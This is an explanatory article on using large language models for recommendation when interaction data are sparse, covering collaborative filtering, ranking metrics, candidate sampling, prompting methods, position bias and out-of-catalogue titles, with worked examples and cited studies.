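# Zero-shot and few-shot recommendation with large language models when interaction data are sparse

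## What makes recommendation hard when there are few interactions?

A recommender system chooses which items to show each user, such as the films on a streaming site's home page. Most recommenders learn to do this from interactions, which are recorded events between a user and an item, such as clicks, purchases or ratings. This works well for users and items with long records but poorly for new ones, a difficulty engineers call the cold-start problem. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, may help because their training text covers many products and the people who like them. Recommendation is called zero-shot when the model is given no examples of the task, and few-shot when it is given a handful.

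### Learning from other people's choices

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) divide recommenders into two families in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Content filtering describes each item (a film's genre and actors, for example) and matches the description with a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering uses only the past behaviour of many users. Koren et al. judge collaborative filtering generally more accurate than content filtering, but weaker for new products and new users. The patterns it uses, which exist only across many users' interactions, are called the collaborative signal.

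Take an invented toy shop whose customers give toys one to five stars:

| | Chess set | Jigsaw | Water pistol | Kite | Marble run (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Cleo | 4 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Dev (new) | – | – | – | – | – |

A nearest-neighbour method recommends products using customers' ratings, without considering what the products are. To choose between showing Cleo a jigsaw or a kite, a shop using this method finds the customers whose ratings most resemble hers. Ana is one of them and preferred the jigsaw, so the shop shows Cleo the jigsaw.

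Matrix factorisation reaches the same answer by another route. It gives every user u a vector p and every item i a vector q, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Real systems use about 20 to 100 entries per vector, but this example uses two. The vectors are (2.5, 0.5) for Ana, (0.5, 2.5) for Ben and (2, 1) for Cleo, and (2, 0) for the chess set, (1.5, 0.5) for the jigsaw, (0, 2) for the water pistol and (0.5, 1.5) for the kite. They reproduce all ten known ratings exactly and predict Cleo's two missing ratings as 3.5 for the jigsaw and 2.5 for the kite. One could read the first entry as a taste for quiet indoor play and the second as a taste for running about, though the method doesn't use these labels.

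Training finds the vectors by making the following sum as small as possible, where r is a known rating and λ sets a penalty that keeps the vectors from growing too large:

Σ over known pairs (u, i) of [ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ(‖p_u‖² + ‖q_i‖²) ]

A common procedure goes through the known ratings one at a time, computes the prediction error, and slightly adjusts the two vectors involved to reduce it. None of the known ratings is for the marble run, so training never changes its vector from the starting values. The known ratings fit equally well whether that vector is (2, 0), which would match the marble run to the chess set, or (0, 2), which would match it to the water pistol. The known ratings don't determine Dev's row either.

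The two defects have different consequences, though. Koren and colleagues also describe a fuller model that adds average effects: score = μ + b_i + b_u + p_u · q_i, where μ is the overall mean, b_i is how far item i is above or below that mean, and b_u is how generous user u tends to be. If every untrained term is set to zero, Dev's predicted scores become μ + b_i, which ranks the toys by their average rating and gives him an impersonal but usable list. But a given customer's predicted score for every new toy is μ + b_u, so all new toys tie.

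Real tables are far emptier than the toy shop's. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of toy purchases and reviews from Amazon with 19,421 users, 11,924 items and 148,185 interactions. Only about one cell in 1,560 is filled, even though the set excludes all users and items with fewer than five interactions.

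### The usual baselines

Experiments on new users and items often compare a new method with the same few baselines. The most-popular baseline shows everyone the items with the most interactions. BM25, a formula from text search, ranks items by the keywords their descriptions share with a text about the user, such as a profile or the joined descriptions of past purchases. Nearest-neighbour methods make recommendations the way the toy shop did for Cleo. SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, predicts the next item in a user's history with self-attention, a mechanism that weighs each past item by its relevance to the next choice.

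SASRec computes a user's vector from the vectors of the items in their history instead of storing one for each user. It then scores each item by taking the dot product of the user's vector and the item's, much as matrix factorisation does. A new user with three purchases therefore gets a sensible vector without retraining, but a new item still has no trained vector.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested SASRec on new users and new items in the Amazon toys data, having it rank the whole catalogue. They measured Recall@10, the share of the items a user went on to choose that appear in the top ten. For users absent from training, who had one to ten past interactions each, Recall@10 was 0.0418, against 0.0672 for warm users, who have interactions in the training data. For items absent from training it was 0.0012, against 0.0675 for warm items. A random ranking would score about 0.0008, so SASRec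 is close to guessing on new items. This estimate is shaky because only 48 toys were new, but the same test gave 0.0007 on short videos (730 new items) and 0.0015 on computer games (635 new items).

### What "cold start" and "unseen" can mean

"Cold start" covers several situations, and a method that handles one of them may be useless in another. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, distinguish nine tasks, according to whether the user, the item or both are new, whether they have no interactions or fewer than some number k, and whether the service has any other users to learn from. Five cases matter most for language models:

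| What is new | What there is to go on | What can still produce a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A user with no interactions | A profile at best: age, occupation, work history | Most-popular list; matching the profile with item descriptions |
| A user with a few interactions (about five or fewer) | Those items, their descriptions and, at an established service, their trained vectors | SASRec and similar models; text matching; a language model given the history |
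| An item absent from recommendation training | Its description, plus anything a language model has read about it | Text matching; a language model's prior knowledge |
| An item absent from the language model's pretraining too | Its description alone | Text matching; a language model reading the description |
| A whole domain or service | No interactions there by anyone, though perhaps the user's history elsewhere | Methods without training on the service's data; models trained in another domain |

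The boundary between the first two rows comes from *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025) call the case with no interactions "narrow" cold start and the case with about five or fewer "broad". Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere, so a user with nine purchases is cold for Zhang, Zhao and colleagues but warm for Kusano and colleagues. The last row also has variants, and Kusano and colleagues test one in which the system must recommend, for example, films to a user who has bought music.

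The two middle rows are often confused. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Recommendation* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) says that language models "can generalize to unseen candidates" and credits this to the facts, domain expertise and common sense in their pretraining. That explanation fits a 1994 film that a streaming service added yesterday, since the recommender has no interactions for it but the language model may have been trained on many reviews of it. The explanation fits much less well for a film released after the developers collected the training text, because the model has only the film's description and whatever it can infer about films of that sort. Both films are "unseen", but a test on old, well-documented films gives little information about how a model will do with this week's releases.

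"Zero-shot" has a similar problem. In their taxonomy, Zhang, Bei and colleagues use it for a service with no collaborative signal from other users, although the target user may have a short history. People who work on language models usually use it to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples, which can be true even at a service with millions of recorded purchases. Readers learn little from the label unless they are also told whether the user, the item or the domain is new.

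### How language models come into it

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its developers adjust its parameters, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of general text. Its pretraining knowledge is the information about products and tastes that it gains from this text. The text may also contain the ratings that a researcher later uses as a test, a problem known as test-set contamination.

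The simplest way to get a recommendation from a large language model is to ask for one in the prompt, which is the text given to the model. Kusano and colleagues' prompt begins with an instruction to pick the ten candidates the user might like and return their numbers in order of preference. It then gives the user's profile or past items, followed by a numbered list of 50 candidates. This is training-free recommendation if nobody has trained the model on recommendation data from the service in question.

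A prompt may also include in-context examples, which are other users' histories, each paired with the item that user chose next. The examples affect the model's answer only as part of the text it is continuing, and its parameters don't change. The target user's own history is part of the question and doesn't count as an example, so a prompt with five of that user's past purchases and no in-context examples is still zero-shot.

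Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parameters. It continues the training on data for a particular task, for instance histories paired with the next purchase. Some fine-tuned recommenders answer with a title, others with a short code called a semantic ID, which is computed from the item's description. Updating every parameter of a large model costs a great deal of memory, and so many experiments use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

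h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves like the original before training. In the language model GPT-3, W can be a square matrix with 12,288 rows, which holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file that stores the result of training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A shop with little data can therefore afford to train a large model briefly, but whether this helps has to be tested.

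### Scoring a ranked list

To test a recommender on past data, researchers hide part of each user's history, often only the last item, and check where the hidden ("true") items appear in the ranking. Each of four metrics turns these positions into a score for each user, and researchers average the scores over users. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) gives the formulas for several true items.

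- Recall@k is the number of true items in the top k, divided by the number of true items in all.
- NDCG@k also rewards high placement. A true item at rank r ≤ k earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by what a perfect ranking would earn.
- Hit rate at k is 1 if at least one true item is in the top k, and 0 otherwise.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item ranks above a randomly chosen other item.

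Suppose a model ranks 50 candidates and places the three true items at ranks 2, 5 and 14. Two of the three are in the top ten, so Recall@10 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. For NDCG@10, rank 2 contributes 1/log₂3 ≈ 0.631, rank 5 contributes 1/log₂6 ≈ 0.387, and rank 14 contributes nothing. A perfect ranking, with the true items at ranks 1, 2 and 3, would score 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so NDCG@10 = 1.018/2.131 ≈ 0.48. If the item at rank 2 moved to rank 1, NDCG@10 would rise to 0.65 but Recall@10 would not change. The hit rate is 1 in both cases. When each user has only one true item, hit rate and recall are equal, as *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) points out, and papers use the two names interchangeably.

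### Fifty candidates or twelve thousand

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many items the model had to rank. In some tests, the model ranks the whole catalogue, which is everything the service can recommend. In others, it ranks a smaller candidate set, typically the true items plus a random sample of others. Candidate sets reduce the computation needed. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), one full test on Rees46, a large shopping dataset, requires 887,369 recommendation lists over 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. With language models, all the candidates also have to fit into a prompt.

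Comparing Recall@10 scores from candidate sets of different sizes can be misleading, because the score expected by chance differs. The candidate sets of Kusano and colleagues contain three true items and 47 random ones. A random ordering puts any given item in the top ten with probability 10/50, so chance Recall@10 is 0.20. In the full toy catalogue of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, it is 10/11,924, or about 0.0008. BM25, matching the age, gender and occupation of film viewers with film descriptions, scored 0.202 in the 50-candidate test, which is about chance. SASRec scored 0.0675 on warm items in the full toy catalogue, which is a third of BM25's score but about eighty times chance.

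Dividing the scores by the chance rate does not make the comparison fair either. With 50 candidates, a perfect ranking scores 1.0, which is only five times chance, so no method could match the eighty times chance that SASRec reached.

Testing on a small candidate set can rank the methods in the wrong order. Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, give an example with 10,000 items and five test cases, each with one true item. Recommender A always places the true item at rank 100. Recommender C places it at ranks 212, 2, 743, 5,342 and 1,548. On the full catalogue, Recall@10 is 0 for A and 0.2 for C. When each true item was ranked against only 99 random others, A scored 1.0 and C averaged 0.567. An item at rank 100 out of 10,000 is no use to a shopper who looks at ten items, but it almost always makes the top ten against 99 random others. The same reversal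 occurred with real recommenders on film ratings, where the worst recommender scored best on the sampled test. Of the metrics above, only AUC avoids this problem, on average over many samples, but it gives no special weight to the top of the list.

The way wrong candidates are sampled also matters. The original tests of BERT4Rec, a sequential recommender comparable to SASRec, used 100 wrong candidates sampled in proportion to their popularity. This removes most of the advantage that a baseline recommending the most popular items would have if the candidates were sampled uniformly.

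Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling where it can be avoided, and offer corrections where it can't. The simplest converts a rank s among m sampled items into an estimated rank in a catalogue of n items: 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. When one true item is ranked against 49 random others from the toy catalogue, first place gives an estimated rank of 1, and second place gives 244. A test with 50 candidates can show whether a model separates plausible items from random ones, but it is too coarse to show whether the right toy would make the top ten of the whole catalogue.

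## How does a language model rank items without being trained to recommend?

Language models are too slow to read a million product descriptions for every user. Services therefore pick a candidate set with a faster method, such as SASRec, and use the language model as a reranker, which only reorders that set.

Take an invented user who has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Total Recall* and *The Matrix*. The service has to order four candidates: *Notting Hill*, *Minority Report*, *Finding Nemo* and *Heat*. A pretrained model can help in several ways, at very different prices (a call is one run of the model on one text):

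| Method | Calls per user for K candidates | What limits K |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an ordered list | 1 | Prompt length; accuracy falls as the list grows |
| Ask about one item at a time | K | Time and money |
| Ask about every pair | K(K − 1)/2, so 6 for four candidates and 19,900 for 200 | Time and money, much sooner |
| Score each title's probability | K, though all share the same history | Time; access to token probabilities |
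| Let the model name items | 1 | No candidate set, but the model must know the items |
| Compare embeddings | 1, with item vectors computed in advance | Almost nothing; it can rank a whole catalogue |

### Asking for an order

The prompt contains the five films, a numbered list of candidates and an instruction to rank the candidates in order of preference. An answer of "2, 4, 1, 3" ranks candidate 2, *Minority Report*, first and candidate 3, *Finding Nemo*, last.

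A program can also rank the candidates without having the model write out a list. It labels them A to D, asks the model which one the user would watch next, and looks up the probability the model gives each label as its next token. Probabilities of 0.08, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.17 give the order B, D, A, C, the same as before. This method needs a probability for every label, which hosted models often don't supply. Lyu and Xia (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, could get only the 20 highest token probabilities from OpenAI's ordinary interface, so they had GPT-6-Sol and the weaker GPT-6-Luna write out complete orderings, with reasoning switched off.

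Their test is useful because the models are recent and the candidates are hard to rank. Each candidate set contained an Amazon customer's true next item and the other items that SASRec scored highest for that customer. The prompt gave the customer's ten latest items, with short descriptions. On films, with 200 candidates instead of 20, GPT-6-Sol's median response time rose from 1.4 to 6.8 seconds and its NDCG@10 fell from 0.307 to 0.099. A random order would score 0.227 with 20 candidates and 0.023 with 200.

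SASRec scored about 0.096 on films at every candidate-set size. The comparison is unfair to SASRec at the smaller sizes, because the true item is placed among the items SASRec ranks highest. It is fair with 200 candidates, because these are SASRec's top 200. At that size, GPT-6-Sol barely improved on SASRec for films (0.099 against 0.096), but improved more for computer games (0.122 against 0.081) and much more for books (0.183 against 0.082). None of these customers was new, so the results are weak evidence about cold start.

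Lyu and Xia also tried OpenAI Decisions, a service that runs GPT-6-Luna and returns a probability for every listed option. It took 0.16 seconds for 200 films, but its NDCG@10 was only 0.053.

### One item or one pair at a time

A pointwise prompt contains the five watched films and a single candidate, and asks whether the user is likely to watch it next, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ranking by the bare answers would leave many ties. The usual score is therefore the probability of a "1", computed from the raw scores z₁ and z₀ that the model gives the two tokens:

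s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

If z₀ is 0 for all four films and z₁ is 2 for *Minority Report*, 0.5 for *Heat*, −1 for *Notting Hill* and −1.5 for *Finding Nemo*, the scores are 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.18. Each film has its own prompt, so the order of the candidates can't affect the result.

Lyu and Xia ran Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on a single data-centre GPU. It took 6.1 seconds to score 200 films one at a time and 0.4 seconds to score them together by their labels. Scoring them one at a time produced a better ranking, with an NDCG@10 of 0.059 against 0.034. A bigger model didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter version took 25 seconds and scored 0.037.

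In pairwise prompting, the model chooses which of two films the user would prefer, and films are ranked by how many comparisons they win. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons than testing every pair, but it assumes that the answers are consistent, so that if *Heat* beats *Notting Hill* and *Notting Hill* beats *Finding Nemo*, *Heat* also beats *Finding Nemo*. The model's choice may also still depend on which film is listed first.

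### Scoring titles by their probability

Language models are trained to predict text, so one can simply measure how well a title continues the user's history. If title i consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, its score is

score(i) = log P(title i | history) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | history, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

*Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling* (Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers, 2021) introduced this method. The paper used the probability of the whole text, including the history, which gives the same ranking because the history is the same for every candidate.

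Here the prompt contains only the five watched titles, separated by commas. Suppose *Heat* is one token with a log-probability of −5.0, and *Minority Report* is two tokens with log-probabilities of −5.2 and −0.4. The sums are −5.0 and −5.6, so *Heat* ranks higher. But summing puts long titles at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging over tokens gives −5.0 and −2.8, so *Minority Report* ranks higher. However, "Report" is easy to predict after "Minority" whatever the user's taste, and this raises the title's average. Famous titles also have high probabilities after almost any history, which requires a separate correction.

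Sileo and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on picking from five films the one a user had liked. Listing five other films the user liked in the prompt worked about as well as listing more. The smallest GPT-2 beat matrix factorisation trained on ratings from fewer than 50 users, and the next size up beat it when there were fewer than 100. The method therefore suited a new service, at least for widely discussed films. GPT-2 did better than chance even with no user history, because it had learned which films are popular.

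In another early attempt, in 2020, Penha and Hauff used BERT, an older language model, to estimate whether a film title plausibly followed a prompt. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a general language model that predicted a user's film ratings from up to 500 of their past ratings. This worked far better than filling the prompt with examples from several other users, with only a few ratings for each.

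### Letting the model name items

A model can also recommend without a candidate set. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Steck and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 and other models conversations in which people asked for film suggestions, and had the models write 20 titles. A program that tolerates small spelling differences then matched the titles to a film dataset.

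For the example user, a model might write "Minority Report, RoboCop, Ex Machina". If the service has only the first of these, only one of the three generated titles can be recommended. The computation required doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, but the model can't recommend a film released after its training text was collected unless the prompt includes that film.

### Comparing embeddings

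A text embedding model turns the user's history into a vector u and each item's description into a vector v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose the five watched films are represented by the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the candidates by (0.6, 0.8) for *Minority Report*, (1, 0) for *Heat*, (0, 1) for *Notting Hill* and (−0.6, 0.8) for *Finding Nemo*. All these vectors have length 1, so their cosines equal their dot products. The candidates score 0.96, 0.80, 0.60 and 0, and rank in that order. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The service embeds each item once, when it enters the catalogue, and a new item needs only a description.

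### The study that later work builds on

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, tested the first method in detail. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, a user's history and 20 candidates, made up of the item the user chose next and 19 random items. The prompt identified items only by title. The researchers used all 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, and 6,000 buyers of computer games on Amazon. These users and items already had interaction data, but GPT-3.5 had no training on either service's data.

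They compared three prompts. The plain one listed the history in order. A second added a sentence naming the most recent item. The third turned the user's own history into a worked example: after these films, the right recommendation was *Dead Presidents*, and now that the user has watched that, what next? These are the NDCG@10 scores, with the random score added by calculation:

| Method | Trained on this dataset | Films | Games |
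|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| BM25 | No | 0.179 | 0.346 |
| UniSRec, a recommender pretrained on other data | No | 0.267 | 0.407 |
| GPT-3.5, plain history | No | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| GPT-3.5, latest item stressed | No | 0.442 | 0.535 |
| GPT-3.5, example from own history | No | 0.458 | 0.531 |
| Most popular | Yes | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| Matrix factorisation | Yes | 0.643 | 0.663 |
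| SASRec | Yes | 0.789 | 0.759 |

GPT-3.5 clearly uses information that keyword matching lacks. Film titles share few words, and BM25 did worse than chance on them. But ranking films by popularity beat every GPT-3.5 prompt, and ranking games by popularity did about as well as GPT-3.5. Choosing the candidate items at random favours the popularity baseline, but any shop with sales records can easily compute it.

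GPT-3.5 drew on which films the user had watched but made little use of their order. Shuffling the history left the results about the same, while replacing it with random items made them worse. Stressing the latest item helped the model use some of the order. Increasing the history from the 5 latest items to 50 lowered the scores. This is mildly encouraging for users with only a few interactions, although the five items came from people with longer records.

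Model size mattered in a smaller run with 200 users. Alpaca-7B scored 0.231 on films, which is chance level. GPT-3.5 scored 0.488 on films and 0.503 on games, while GPT-4 scored 0.467 on films and 0.629 on games.

Hou and colleagues then made the task more realistic by replacing the easy random candidates with the top three items from each of seven retrieval methods. They did not add the true item if all seven methods had missed it. On these candidates, GPT-3.5 could compete with simple trained models, though it had not been trained to recommend. It scored 0.069 on films, ahead of matrix factorisation (0.044) and the most-popular list (0.041) but behind SASRec (0.105). On games it scored 0.028, slightly below matrix factorisation at 0.030.

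### Why the order of the candidates matters

SASRec gives an item the same score wherever it stands in a list. A language model may not, and this dependence on order is called position bias. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trace it to two parts of the usual design. The model processes text from left to right, so the tokens of the fourth candidate can draw on the first three, but not the other way round. The model also encodes how far apart tokens are, and the fourth candidate is farther from the user's history than the first. The score of candidate i therefore depends on more than the history H and the candidate's own text cᵢ:

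sᵢ = f(H, cᵢ, candidates before i, position of i)

*Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how the order of the candidates affected GPT-3.5's recommendations for 200 users from each of four datasets. On books, the model's first choice was correct between 21% and 37% of the time, depending on the order, and the low end is close to chance. Moving the correct item changed accuracy much more than rearranging the incorrect ones. With 20 candidates, the model did no better than chance when the correct item was listed after fifteenth place for books, or after about fifth place for films, music and news.

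Position bias also affects larger open models. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rank the same candidates listed in forward and reverse order. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of item pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones average 0. For films, tau was 0.67 with 10 candidates, 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. A tau of 0.47 means that reversing the list flips the order of about a quarter of all pairs.

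Always discounting the early places in a list won't correct position bias, because the direction of the bias differs between models. GPT-3.5 did worst when the true item came last. Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that Llama 3.2 3B favoured late positions. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a preference for a place in the list from a preference for a token such as "A". Most shuffling experiments change an item's place and label at once, so they can't separate the two effects.

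Newer models have largely overcome position bias on multiple-choice questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer between four positions. Accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B when it answered directly, and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly and by 1.5 when told to think step by step. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also reports little variation on recommendation questions with four to ten options, except for Llama models.

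Those lists are short, though, and an exam question has one right answer that a model can work out. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models choose items nearer the front of the list as the number of options grows. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), even DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, ranked the correct musical instrument noticeably higher when it was listed first than when it was listed tenth or twentieth.

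Lyu and Xia provide the most direct evidence on a current model. When they reshuffled a list of 20 films, GPT-6-Luna, used through Decisions, moved the true item into or out of the top ten for 35% of users. Two unrelated random orders would do so for 50%. The average NDCG@10 hardly changed, so a benchmark that reports only averages would have missed these shifts.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the candidates several times, rank them each time and combine the rankings. Hou and colleagues used three rounds. A common way to combine the rankings is the Borda count, which with four candidates gives 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on. *Minority Report* would get 11 points for coming first, second and first, and *Heat* would get 9 for coming second, first and third. Three rounds require three calls to the model, which becomes expensive when each candidate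 is a long text such as a CV.

Averaging several rankings makes the result steadier but not necessarily more accurate. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a combination of three rankings did worse than the average single ranking on books, films and news, and better only on music.

In iterative selection, the model picks the single best candidate, which is removed, and then picks again from the reshuffled remainder. In a 2025 experiment by Bito and colleagues, this raised tau between the rankings produced from forward and reversed lists of 30 films from 0.47 to 0.69. It also raised Recall@5 on films from 0.43 to 0.50, but lowered it on books from 0.53 to 0.44. Ranking 20 films one at a time takes 20 calls, though a service that shows only five films can stop after five. Choosing five at a time takes only 4 calls to rank all 20, but lowers tau from 0.72 to 0.61.

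Ma and colleagues' own remedy, STELLA, first measures the bias. It runs the model on past data where the true item is known, puts that item in every position, and records in a table T how often the model picks position j when the true item is at i. It then shuffles the real candidates several times and updates each candidate's probability after each answer:

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × T(position of candidate i, position the model picked)

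Suppose a model picks the first candidate in a list 50% of the time when it is the true item and 25% of the time when it isn't. For the fourth candidate, the rates are 30% and 5%. Being picked then doubles the first candidate's odds of being the true item, but multiplies the fourth candidate's odds by six.

The 2026 comparison by Bito and colleagues covers all these remedies with 25 candidates. Its results for Llama 3.2 3B are typical of the three small models tested. Tau here is the average agreement between rankings of the same films in different orders, and the hit rate is for the top five:

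| Remedy | Calls | Tau, films | Hit rate, films | Hit rate, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.64 | 0.556 | 0.215 |
| Three shuffles, averaged | 3 | 0.75 | 0.548 | 0.230 |
| Iterative selection | 25 | 0.83 | 0.563 | 0.212 |
| STELLA, adapted to lists | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.12 | 0.592 | 0.235 |

STELLA finds more of the true items than the other methods, but the rest of its ranking is close to arbitrary. Its calibration is done only once but can take 18,750 calls (150 candidate sets, 25 positions, five repeats). Iterative selection is the most consistent method, but it takes 25 calls instead of one and improves accuracy very little. Scoring the candidates one at a time also takes 25 calls, but the prompts are shorter, can run in parallel, and have no position bias. Iterative selection is therefore justified only if the model judges better when it can compare candidates,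 and these results don't establish that.

A model can also be built to ignore the order of the candidates. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito and colleagues block each candidate's tokens from drawing on the other candidates and assign position numbers as if each candidate came directly after the history. The model then scores the whole list in one call, with a tau of 0.99 on films. This requires access to the model's internals, and the method is not training-free because they also fine-tuned the model on recommendation data.

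### Titles that are not in the catalogue

A language model can name items that are not on the candidate list or do not exist, unlike SASRec, which can only score existing items. This is a minor problem when the prompt lists the candidates. GPT-3.5 named something outside the list in about 3% of cases, and Hou and colleagues suggest rerunning those cases or counting them as wrong. The rate depends on the model. For beauty products, *Beyond Utility* (2024) reports 0.5% non-existent items for GPT-4o and 23% for a Mistral model. Typical errors were truncated titles, two titles merged into one, and wrong details such as the bottle size.

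When a model isn't given a list of candidates, how often it recommends items outside the catalogue depends more on the catalogue than on the model. He et al. found about 95% of GPT-4's film titles in the IMDB film database. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a user's 30 latest interactions and asked for ten items. The share outside the catalogue was 0.6–2.7% for films, 11.6–38.7% for local businesses on Yelp and 49.3–61.0% for toys on Amazon. Some of those toys may exist elsewhere, but the shop can't sell them. Ravikumar hypothesizes that the rates differ because web text mentions film titles very often but rarely mentions most toys by their full product names.

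A model may write the title of a catalogue item slightly differently, so its recommendations have to be matched to catalogue titles. Exact comparison is too strict because it rejects "Se7en" when the catalogue has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". The common fuzzy rule accepts a match whenever all the words of one title occur in the other. This is too loose, since a recommendation of *Alien Nation* would match a catalogue entry for *Alien*. On a sample of toy recommendations, the fuzzy rule matched 93.8% to the catalogue, while a human annotator matched 48.9%. A published rate of invented items is therefore hard to interpret unless the matching rule is known.

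Other repairs guarantee that the recommended item is in the catalogue. BIGRec, one of the systems in the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each invented title with the most similar catalogue item. Constrained decoding instead blocks every token that can't lead to an existing title. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) does this with a tree of all the titles, so that after "Minority" only continuations found in the catalogue remain. Trained recommenders use the same method with item codes. With either repair, if the model would otherwise have recommended a toy that doesn't exist, the nearest real one may be a poor substitute.

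Asking the model how sure it is does little to filter out titles that aren't in the catalogue. In Ravikumar's test, average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every model and catalogue, while the share of suggested titles that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Dropping the low-confidence titles changed the share outside the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points.

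## What does pretraining supply in place of interaction data?

Suppose a model ranks *Minority Report* first for a user who has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Total Recall* and *The Matrix*. The model may have learned relevant facts in pretraining, such as that *Minority Report* is science fiction and, like *Blade Runner* and *Total Recall*, is based on a story by Philip K. Dick. It may have learned an association between the titles, because people often mention *Minority Report* and *Blade Runner* in the same review, list or forum thread. Or it may simply be able to match a user's taste to a description, in which case a two-line summary of an unknown film would have worked as well as the famous title.

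The model has facts and associations only if they were in its training text. Matching an item to a user needs only a description of the item in the prompt, so it still works for a film released last week. But only associations carry information about what other people chose, which a recommender normally gets from interactions.

### How text can stand in for other people's choices

SASRec learns that two films go together when the same users watch both. A language model can learn something similar from pages that name both. A forum post that recommends *Minority Report* to fans of *Blade Runner* carries some of the same information as a viewing history, and training on many such posts raises the probability the model gives to *Minority Report* after *Blade Runner*. For much-discussed films, these probabilities can roughly follow what people watch.

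Pretraining is a poor substitute for interaction data when people write little about an item, and titles don't make up for this. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) points out that one or two words can sum up a hit film or book, while ordinary clothes have much less informative titles. People also rarely write about dull but common purchases such as bin bags, though a supermarket's records show what people buy with them.

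Users' habits also differ between services, even for the same items. He et al. trained simple recommenders on MovieLens ratings and tested them on film requests from the discussion site Reddit, using only films present in both. The recommenders beat random guessing but did much worse than ones trained on Reddit. Training on MovieLens first and Reddit second was no better than training on Reddit alone. If two groups of film fans differ this much, the associations a model learns from general web text will only partly fit the users of any particular service.

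### Testing each kind of knowledge

Penha and Hauff's *What does BERT know about books, movies and music?* (2020) was an early attempt to test BERT's knowledge of items' content separately from its knowledge of which items the same people like. When BERT had to fill in an album's genre without the album's name, its best guesses were pop (probability 0.095) and rock (0.075). Given "Tom Petty : Greatest Hits", it put rock at 0.73. Overall, BERT did better on the tests of content.

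*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* repeats the comparison with later models, though none is current. The best scores came from different models in different rows:

| What the model had to pick | Chance | Best, Amazon products | Best, MovieLens films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand or director of the user's next item | 25% | 78% | 71% |
| Item that often goes with the given ones | 10% | 75% | 67% |
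| Item with the most similar set of buyers or viewers | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| User with the most similar history | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| Item closest to the user's vector in a trained recommender | 10% | 11% | 13% |

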